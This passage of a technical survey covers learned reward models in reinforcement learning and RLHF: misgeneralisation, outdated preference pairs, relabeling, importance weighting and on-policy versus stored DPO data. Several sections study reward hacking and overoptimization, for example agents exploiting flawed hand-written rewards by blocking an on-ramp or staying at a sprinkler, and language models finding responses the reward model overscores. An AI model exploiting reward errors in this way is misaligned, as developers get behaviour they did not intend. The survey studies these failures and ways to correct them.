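A rough calculation shows why averaging the five networks' predictions helps. Suppose the best inside cell has a predicted reward of 2, and the predictions for the 200 or so outside cells are random, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. The highest of 200 such predictions is typically about 2.7, so the agent gets the most predicted reward by finding that cell and staying there. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging cuts the spread to 0.45 and the highest prediction to about 1.2, so the agent stays inside.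 Averaging does not remove an error that all five networks share.

These experiments used simple environments and simple true rewards. McKinney and colleagues note similar failures in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments but do not know whether the cause was the same.

### What the reward model responds to

A reward model can also be accurate on its training data for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such cases with saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the model's output. They trained their reward models directly on the true rewards of an expert's recorded steps, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

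In the CoinFlipGoal environment, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner of a grid, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering it. The reward model receives an image from before each step and one from after it. Computing the true reward requires finding the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. The saliency maps showed that the model mostly ignored the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal was visible in the second image and 0 otherwise.

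They checked this with hand-made images:

| Hand-made step | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | Negative |

A reward model that uses this shortcut can still train a good policy. In an environment with a goal in both corners, the model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative at other times. Agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, probably because the output was still highest at a goal. But if the environment contained an object that removed every goal, the model would reward the agent for touching it, and relabeling a log would give any such steps a reward of 1.

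In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward model relied on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the model attended to the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from both games, the Breakout model's outputs did not change, but the Seaquest model's became noisy. A policy trained on the noisy rewards still performed fairly well. So label errors don't always hurt the policy, and a developer who checks only the policy can miss them.

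### Comparisons of behaviour the agent has abandoned

These failures suggest collecting comparisons from a wider range of behaviour, but Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods already use too many comparisons on behaviour the agent no longer produces. They call this query-policy misalignment. PEBBLE, for example, can select the clips on which its reward networks disagree most, and these often come from older policies. Comparing these clips may improve the reward model overall but do little to help the agent's current learning.

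On three walking and running tasks, the current policy was unlikely to produce the clips that PEBBLE selected. Selecting only recent clips raised this likelihood and substantially improved performance.

Their full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE:

- **Recent comparisons.** It picks clips at random from the latest episodes, usually the last ten. The version of PEBBLE they compared it with picks from the last 100.
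- **Hybrid replay.** While feedback continues, half of each training batch comes from those recent episodes and half from the whole buffer.
- **Shorter clips.** It cuts each compared pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label, which gives the reward model more training data.

QPA still relabels the whole buffer after each reward model update. It uses one reward network instead of three.

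The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, an extension of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own high-confidence predictions for clips that have not been compared. The last column shows results for soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Each result is an average of five runs, and a program chose the preferred clip in each comparison.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
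|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Walking on four legs | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Standing, humanoid robot | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Standing, humanoid robot | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the best average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 tested combinations of task and number of comparisons. Some leads were small compared with the variation between runs, especially on the robot-arm tasks. QPA also beat PEBBLE on the running task with 100 comparisons answered by two people.

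The researchers then tested comparisons in which 20% or 50% of the clips came from the whole buffer and the rest from recent episodes. Both mixtures did worse than recent clips alone on the walking and running tasks. The researchers argue that sampling from the whole buffer finds valuable behaviour only by chance and otherwise wastes feedback.

They also give a bound on the critic's error. If ε is the average error of the reward model and α is the average error of the critic in estimating returns under that reward model, both measured over the steps the current policy takes, then

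average error in the policy's estimated value ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the estimated return. The reward model's mistakes on states outside that average do not directly affect the bound, which is a reason to concentrate comparisons on recent behaviour.

But this bound concerns how well the critic evaluates the current policy. To improve the policy, the critic must also compare the policy's actions with alternatives, and it learns about many of those from old records. Suppose the robot in the previous section now walks, and nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward model are between walking clips. The model accurately gives walking 0.7 per step but wrongly extrapolates to 0.8 for rearing up. Relabeling puts that 0.8 on every old record of rearing, so the critic learns that rearing is better, and the robot starts rearing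 again. The error persists unless people are still comparing clips, in which case the new clips show the rearing and the model is corrected.

### When recent comparisons are too narrow

In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree that outdated clips make poor comparisons. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips that the current policy is likely to produce, but they found that this alone gives the agent guidance that is too local. The reward model overfits to early feedback, and the critic then overestimates values.

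PoLiCER deals with this by sometimes resetting the reward model and its Q-function, using the critic's outputs to decide when. A reset discards some or all of what a network has learned so that the network can learn again from the stored data. Relabeling alone leaves the critic's weights unchanged. PoLiCER outperformed earlier methods on walking, running and robot-arm tasks, but it also selects clips in a new way, so that result alone does not show how much the resets contributed.

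*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem called confirmation bias. A reward model trained on few comparisons makes mistakes, the Q-function fits those mistakes, and the policy gets worse. The Q-function also tends to overestimate actions that the buffer does not contain, and bootstrapping carries these errors back to earlier states. Because the policy produces the clips for the next round of feedback, the errors can persist.

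Their method, SEER, changes both the reward model and the critic. For the reward model, it softens the labels, so that a clear preference counts as, say, 90% instead of 100%. The standard loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows, so training pushes the gap toward infinity. With softened labels the loss is lowest at a finite gap. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), a later version of the method, calculate this gap as

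gap = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

where ε is the amount of softening. At ε = 0.1 the gap is 2.2, which limits how extreme the model's rewards become on the pairs it has seen.

For the critic, both versions train a second, cautious Q-function that uses only actions in the buffer, and penalise the policy for moving far from the behaviour to which this Q-function gives high values. Across six tasks with 100 to 4,000 comparisons, STAR averaged 94% of the score of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, compared with 53% for PEBBLE and 70% for the best earlier method.

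The cautious Q-function protects against errors about actions missing from the buffer, but not against wrong labels on actions that are in it, because it learns from the same relabeled rewards. In the rearing example, the buffer contains plenty of rearing, so the cautious Q-function would also rate it too highly.

### Accuracy near the policy or across the buffer

When comparisons are limited, the reward model's accuracy on the agent's current behaviour trades off against its accuracy on all the behaviour it has to relabel. By the last feedback session in Hu and colleagues' two-legged walking task, the buffer holds about 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes. QPA draws its comparisons from the latest ten episodes, which are 5% of the buffer, and uses the resulting model to relabel all of it. Hybrid replay reduces the effect of errors in the other 95% by drawing each recent step about 20 times as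 often as each older one.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the range of behaviour in the comparisons fundamentally determines how reliable the reward model is, and that methods for choosing efficient comparisons neglect this range.

Hu and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues partly measured different things. Hu and colleagues scored only the agent that trained alongside the reward model, and did not freeze the model and train a fresh agent. Their test with 20% and 50% of clips from the whole buffer therefore shows that wider comparisons slow the original agent's learning, but not whether those comparisons make the labels more accurate on old behaviour. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the setting that was best for the original agent was worst for the fresh ones.

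The right balance therefore depends on how the developers will use the reward model. If they will discard it once the agent is trained, accuracy near the current policy may be enough, as long as feedback continues until the policy stops changing much. QPA's progress stalled on some tasks after feedback ended, possibly because the policy had moved beyond the behaviour people had compared. If the developers want to relabel an old log for a new agent, or train offline, the reward model needs to be accurate on much more of the data.

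### Repairing a hand-written reward

Another option is to start from a reward function that a person has written and use comparisons only to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. The repaired reward is the hand-written one plus a learned correction:

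r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

If the written reward is wrong about only a few transitions, the correction can be simpler than a whole reward function, and may need fewer comparisons. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect episodes from that policy and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
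3. Ask which episode is better in each pair, with one episode from each policy.
4. Reset the correction network and train it on all the comparisons so far.

The loss for the correction has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · average of [ g(A)² + g(B)² ] over pairs the written reward ranks correctly + λ₂ · average of g(preferred)² over pairs it ranks wrongly

L_pref is the standard Bradley–Terry loss for the repaired reward, and g(A) is the total correction over episode A, with later steps discounted. The second term penalizes changes where the written reward already agrees with the person. The third penalizes raising the reward of the preferred episode, so fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the other episode's reward incurs a smaller penalty.

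Suppose the written reward gives 10 to an episode where a robot exploits a loophole and 4 to one where it does some of its job, but the person prefers the second. Raising the second episode's reward by 8 or lowering the first's by 8 would reverse the ranking. The third term favours lowering the first, which suits a reward function whose mistakes are mostly rewards that are too high. Behaviour that neither policy has shown keeps roughly its written reward, though the correction network can still extrapolate wrongly there. The researchers reduce λ₁ and λ₂ as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the comparisons can eventually override these assumptions.

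They tested the method on four tasks where the written reward leads to bad behaviour:

| Task | Problem with the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Traffic on a highway | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge |
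| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler |

A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward model from scratch, on all four tasks. With nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic.

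In the tomato task, a reward model learned from scratch rewarded every step on a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit, so the agent stayed at one tomato. Another method learned a correction with the ordinary loss, using comparisons between episodes from its current policy. That policy went to the sprinkler, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR avoided this lack of exploration by including episodes from the reference policy in its comparisons. When the researchers replaced half of PBRR's comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone, it learned less efficiently and less stably, although it eventually did better on the pandemic task.

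PBRR can work with a poor reference policy, since replacing the policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. The written reward matters more. When the researchers replaced it with a random network, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato task. PBRR still worked when the written reward was too low for some good behaviour, but it needed more comparisons on the tomato task.

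PBRR can also stop improving too early. Suppose the agent can choose among four places, and the reference policy always goes to the third. If the repaired reward sends the agent to a place that is better than the third but not the best, every comparison is consistent with the reward, so PBRR has no reason to correct it further.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran a version of the fresh-agent test. They trained new policies on the final repaired rewards with different random seeds, and these performed near-optimally on the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. PBRR may do well here because it retrains a policy after every repair, which already tests whether the reward can guide an agent from its starting point. But on these three tasks, the policies trained during repair started from the reference policy's weights. If the new policies did too, the test was easier than McKinney and colleagues'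 version, where agents started from random weights.

These experiments used an on-policy algorithm, so they do not test the repaired reward on old records. A program could use it to relabel a buffer, because the correction needs only s, a and s′. But for records unlike anything in the compared episodes, the new labels would depend on the written reward and on how the correction network extrapolates.

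The researchers also trained the new policies for longer than they had trained policies during the repair. Performance held up or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task, apparently because the policy found reward model errors that it had not reached in shorter training. They recommend training any new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

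## Reward models that lag behind the language model they train

When developers use a reward model to train a language model, each whole response to a prompt is a single action that ends the episode, so there are no later values to correct. Developers commonly use on-policy algorithms such as PPO, where the language model writes new responses for every update and the reward model scores them immediately, so no stored rewards become outdated. But the preference pairs used to train the reward model can still become outdated, because an earlier version of the language model wrote the responses in them.

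Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way to train a language model with human feedback. Developers first train the model to imitate example responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model. The reward model's scores guide reinforcement learning of the language model. As reinforcement learning continues, the language model's responses look less and less like the ones people compared.

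### Two kinds of stale preference pair

A preference pair can become stale in two ways:

- **Outdated responses.** The current language model would no longer write either response. The label may still be right, but it gives little information about the responses the model writes now.
- **Outdated labels.** The developers have revised their standard since people labeled the pair, so the label may now be wrong.

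Suppose a user asks for help with severe anxiety. One response declines to discuss mental health, and the other suggests breathing exercises and a helpline. Annotators preferred the refusal because their guideline forbade mental health advice. If the developers now allow such advice, relabeling corrects the pair by marking the second response as preferred.

If the current model always gives advice, and its responses differ only in how practical the advice is, the corrected pair still teaches the reward model that advice is better than refusal, but not which advice is better. Relabeling cannot fix this, just as new rewards cannot add missing behaviour to a replay buffer.

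### Judging old pairs by a new standard

Swapping the label is the wrong repair if both responses break the new guideline. Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *The Realignment Problem*, call this the false dichotomy problem. Their method, TRACE, asks a judge model whether each response meets the new guideline, and treats the pair accordingly:

| Response preferred under the old guideline | Other response | What TRACE does |
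|---|---|---|
| Breaks the new guideline | Meets it | Swaps the label |
| Breaks the new guideline | Breaks it | Makes both responses less likely |
| Meets the new guideline | Either | Keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour |

TRACE uses these pairs to train the language model directly, but developers could sort a reward model's training data in the same way. The sorting can miss outdated preferences because TRACE keeps the old preference whenever both responses meet the new guideline, even if they would rank differently under it.

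In results from 2026, Sen Sharma and colleagues used TRACE and 20,000 old pairs to update Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The updated model followed the new guideline in 70.7% of its responses, compared with 52.2% for a simpler method that also used the judge and 58.1% for TRACE without the sorting step. The judge that labeled the data also scored these responses, so its mistakes would not show up in the scores. In a separate human evaluation, a model trained on fully re-annotated data beat TRACE 68.2% of the time.

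Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, re-judged public preference pairs on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small share of the pairs, and language models judged others, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. To save computation, they kept a pair without another judgment if the current reward model's preference already matched its label. Adding discarded pairs with their labels swapped raised the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6.

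The reward model's improvement depended heavily on how the new judgments were made. Labels from language models improved it by 0.1 points without human-labeled examples, and the examples added another 0.9. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had a written guideline for each pair, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol that included search engines and AI assistants. Language-model judges have improved since then, so unguided re-annotation may now work better.

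These researchers were correcting unreliable labels, whereas *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with labels that are outdated because the rules changed. It describes a case from the Chinese company Tencent, which reviews online advertisements under rules that keep changing. Tencent's old records label each advertisement as compliant or not instead of storing preference pairs, but the problem is the same. For example, an advertisement that promises six years of school maths in 15 days may have been labelled compliant before a rule on tutoring advertisements took effect.

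To relabel a record, one model writes an argument that the advertisement breaks the new rules, a second writes a defense of it, and a third uses the relevant rules to decide. The review model then trains with rewards for matching the third model's decision and reasoning. A later stage searches for hidden violations among advertisements that the review model passed with some uncertainty. The table shows the share of violations that each version of the review model caught.

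| Training data | Violations of all rules in the historical test | Violations of the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old records with old labels | 86% | 44% |
| New records only | 43% | 75% |
| New records and 40% of the old ones, with old labels | 79% | 73% |
| Full method, with relabeling | 84% | 84% |

Old records with old labels preserved most of the model's earlier ability but slightly reduced its performance on the new rules. Relabeling the records improved both, although the extra stage may account for some of the gain. In a live test on part of Tencent's traffic, the share of violations missed fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and wrong rejections also fell slightly.

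### Overoptimization as distribution shift

Even if every label is right, training a reward model on outdated responses can cause overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. The language model gradually finds responses that the reward model scores too highly, often ones unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

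Checking whether a reward model still matches people's preferences would require new human judgments throughout training. In scaling experiments in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people. The gold model labels the preference pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the language model trains on the smaller model's scores. Researchers can then check at any point whether the responses are also improving by the gold model's scores.

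The standard protection is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current language model and the original one:

reward used in training = R(s, a) − β · KL(current model, original model)

Here R is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the language model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, but also limits how much the language model can improve.

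### Why more labels of the same kind do not help

With unlimited pairs from the original language model, the reward model would reach the best possible fit to human preferences on that model's responses. But a reward model can never represent human preferences perfectly, so the best fit depends on where it has to be accurate. Ackermann and colleagues express this as

L_current(θ°) ≥ L_current(θ*)

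where L_current is the average prediction error on pairs from the current language model, θ° is the best fit on the original model's responses, and θ* is the best fit on the current model's. The two sides are generally equal only at the start of training. A reward model trained on the original responses therefore stays worse than it could be, however many of those responses people compare.

Suppose people like responses of about 100 words, and the reward model is so simple that it can only learn whether longer is better or worse. The original language model writes short responses, under 100 words, 80% of the time. People compare 1,000 pairs. They choose the longer response if both are short, the shorter one if both are long, and each equally often if one is short and one is long. The longer response wins 800 of the comparisons, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and it would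 learn the same from a million pairs.

The language model then learns to write long responses 80% of the time. Most of its pairs now contain two long responses, and the reward model ranks those in the wrong order.

### Weighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this with importance weighting, the same idea that corrects for old actions in a replay buffer. Each pair in the reward model's training data counts in proportion to how much more likely the current language model is to write it:

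w = [π_now(a_w | s) · π_now(a_l | s)] / [π_old(a_w | s) · π_old(a_l | s)]

Here a_w and a_l are the preferred and rejected responses, and π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original language models give them. The chance of seeing the prompt and the chance that people prefer a_w are the same for both models, so they cancel.

In the example, the current model is a quarter as likely to write each short response and four times as likely to write each long one.

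| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Share in which the longer response won | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 640 | 100% | 1/16 | 40 |
| One short, one long | 320 | 50% | 1 | 320 |
| Both long | 40 | 0% | 16 | 640 |

After weighting, the longer response wins only 200 of 1,000 comparisons. The reward model learns to prefer shorter responses, which is right for most of the pairs the language model now writes, and no one had to compare new responses.

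The correction makes the reward model depend on far fewer labels. The 40 pairs of long responses account for 64% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 95. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 16 instead of 1, keeping the same guarantee would take roughly 256 times as many pairs.

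Ideally, the reward model would be corrected after every update to the language model, but this would take too much computation. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs, then train the language model on its scores for 100,000 responses.
2. Compute a weight for each original pair from the probabilities under the current and original language models.
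3. Retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Measure the KL penalty from the current language model instead of the original one, reset the value network that PPO uses, and train for another 100,000 responses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further stage.

In one set of runs, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because the value network is inaccurate just after each reset.

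### Results on summaries and chatbot responses

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot responses, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's response to a reference response in the dataset. Pythia and Qwen are families of openly available language models.

| Task and language model | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
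|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Training in three stages beat ordinary training in every row, and also beat direct preference optimization, which uses no reward model. The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of the gold model, the method still raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

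However, the weights may not be responsible for most of the improvement. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, ordinary training reached 59.6%, and moving the starting point of the KL penalty without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, but single runs can differ by a few points by chance.

The weights were also almost equal. A response has many words, so the raw probability ratios can be enormous. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the ratio at about 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was about 1.002, and a pair that the current model was ten trillion times less likely to write would have had a weight of 0.97. The comparisons do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether such small differences matter. Better evidence for weighting comes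 from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers used the raw weights. Training in three stages came close to the best possible reward, while ordinary training stalled.

The method needs the original model's probability for every response, so it does not suit public datasets that mix responses from unknown models. It also cannot add information about responses the original model almost never wrote.

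### Adapting to new responses without labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that needs no such probabilities. It trains a reward model on labeled pairs from one source and unlabeled responses from another. The model has one output that learns to predict reward from the labeled pairs and a second that learns to tell the two sets of responses apart. The rest of the network is trained to make the sets hard to tell apart, so that what the reward output learns from the labeled set carries over to the unlabeled one.

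Wu and Choudhury prove that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W₁

where W₁ is the distance between the two sets of responses and K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar responses. Training tries to reduce both terms.

The researchers tested DIAL on four kinds of shift, using a 2-billion-parameter model. DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labeled responses were in English and the target responses were in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labeled text was clean and the target text was full of errors. With ten labeled examples, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the model learned from short arguments and then scored long essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, far below the 0.86 reached by training on labeled essays.

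None of these tests used responses from a language model that was changing during training. The method also assumes that people want the same qualities in both sets. In the length example, training the reward model to represent long responses like short ones could lead it to apply the rule that longer is better to long responses, where the rule is wrong. Weighting avoids this by relying on the few old pairs that resemble the current responses.

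Other methods keep updating the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also gives the reward model the current language model's internal states, which improved performance with little extra computation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains one model to write critiques of responses and a second to score the critiques. Because the critiques change during training, at every step the second model first trains on critiques of examples that have human feedback, then scores critiques of the other examples.

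### Collecting new labels in rounds

The most direct remedy is to ask people to compare the current model's responses. Anthropic did this in 2022, updating its models about once a week with new human feedback, and Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches in 2023. New labels can fix both kinds of staleness, because people see current responses and apply the current standard. But older comparisons in the same dataset still need checking if the standard has changed.

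Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared ways of collecting labels at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 prompts:

| Method | Source of the responses | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Original model | Trains once |
| Rounds | Latest model, replaced every 25,600 choices | Retrains from scratch on all choices so far |
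| Continuous | Latest model, updated every 64 choices | Adjusts after every batch |
| Continuous, with chosen pairs | Same, but only the most informative pair for each prompt | Adjusts after every batch and estimates its own uncertainty |

All three alternatives did better than fixed data. The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of 200,000 fixed ones. For each prompt, it generates 16 responses and selects the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "neutral" rather than two wordings of "positive".

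Shorter rounds work better, but each round requires training new models. Continuous updating avoids this retraining, but earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the language model.

They also project that a million choices could match a billion fixed ones, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. A larger reward model made all the choices and graded the results. Its standard stayed fixed, so the experiment tests how well fresh data correct for outdated responses but does not test outdated labels. This research experiment does not show how Google trains its products.

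### Checking how far the reward model has fallen behind

The lag can be small. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on questions with known answers, using a judge that estimates the probability that each response is correct. Over 25,600 responses written during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The first judge's error did not grow as the language model changed, and its average reward never exceeded the true accuracy. Questions with known answers are an easier case than matters of taste, which have no answer key.

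Developers can also watch for the lag directly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, how often different checkers disagree, and which responses have unusually high rewards but little independent support. It also recommends testing the language model with something other than the reward model that trained it. To handle outdated labels, developers can store each version of the guidelines and prompts with the reward model that used them. If they also record which version applied to each preference pair, they can find the pairs to relabel when the standard changes.

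## Stored and fresh data for fine-tuning language models

Developers can also train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The most widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for a fixed set of stored pairs. A drawback of this simpler approach is that outdated responses and labels in old pairs affect the language model itself.

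### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective in the previous section, which is the reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The language model that maximises this objective gives response y to prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the original model, r is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

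r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

So any language model implies a reward, which is high for responses that have become more likely than they were originally. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is

L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

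where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Before training, π and π_ref are equal, so every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The difference in implied reward is then 0.46, the predicted preference is 61%, and the loss is 0.49.

### Pairs the current model would not write

The loss depends on how much each probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose an old pair contains two responses that the model would each write with probability 10⁻⁸⁰. If training raises the preferred one to 10⁻⁷⁰ and lowers the other to 10⁻⁹⁰, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. The model then fits the label almost perfectly, although in practice it will never write either response.

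A pair of responses that the model does not write is useful only if training on it also changes the responses that the model does write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO update does not change the probability of a response that the data cannot contain. This can hold exactly only if training adjusts each response's probability separately. In a real network, all responses depend on the same weights, so training on one response can also affect similar ones.

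This spillover can be harmful. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes a known problem in which DPO moves probability away from the responses in the data and toward responses that nobody has compared. The loss allows this because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. If the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely, the loss still falls to 0.27, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. Developers usually limit the damage by training for only a few passes through the data.

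As with a reward model, relabeling an old pair corrects the label but teaches little about the responses the model writes now.

### The case for fresh pairs

Instead of using stored responses, the current model can write new ones. In online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes pairs of responses during training and a stronger language model labels them. Tang and colleagues (2024) compared stored data with data from the current model, called on-policy data, and concluded that on-policy data worked better. Li and Khashabi (2025) note in *SIMPLEMIX* that the gap in that study was smallest on general chat prompts.

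Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical explanation. They study a simple version of online DPO. In each round, the current model writes a batch of pairs, a labeler chooses between them, and the DPO loss on that batch determines the next model. Their analysis makes several assumptions:

- The labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward.
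- Each response has a known list of features, training can only change how much weight each feature has, and some set of weights gives the ideal model.
- The ideal model's responses vary in every feature.
- Coverage improves in a regular way as the model gets closer to the ideal one.

The main quantity is C, which measures how poorly the original model covers the kinds of responses that the ideal model would write. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of pairs needed to bring the error in the weights down to ε is

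pairs from the original model only: at least C/ε²

fresh pairs in every round: at most the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

where R limits how far the weights can be from the ideal ones. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, training needs about a million pairs from the original model or about 39,000 fresh ones.

With either stored or fresh data, the first 10,000 or so pairs are unavoidable, because the original model rarely writes anything informative. After that, an online learner's better model writes more informative pairs, so each round makes the next more efficient. An offline learner still needs as many pairs for each improvement in accuracy as it did at the start.

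The theorem for stored data assumes that the original model wrote the responses. Kim and colleagues point out that if another model wrote them, C should measure that model's coverage. A stronger model could cover the ideal responses well, so the result does not show that fresh pairs beat every stored dataset. The trained model also approaches the preferences of whoever labels the pairs, so online DPO with a flawed AI labeler moves the model toward flawed preferences.

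In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how fresh the pairs have to be. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they switched to the latest version of the model for writing responses. For maths problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. For general requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst responses.

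AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark for general requests in this study and the next two, uses a language model to compare responses with those of a reference model. Its win rate corrects for length because language models tend to favour longer responses when judging.

| Training | Maths (Math500) | Maths (NuminaMath) | General requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| DPO on the original model's responses | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
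| DPO, writer updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |

Fresh responses helped on maths problems and helped much more on general requests. Slightly old responses did no measurable harm. On the maths problems, updating the response-generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, and the program can generate responses in large parallel batches between updates.

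### When stored pairs help

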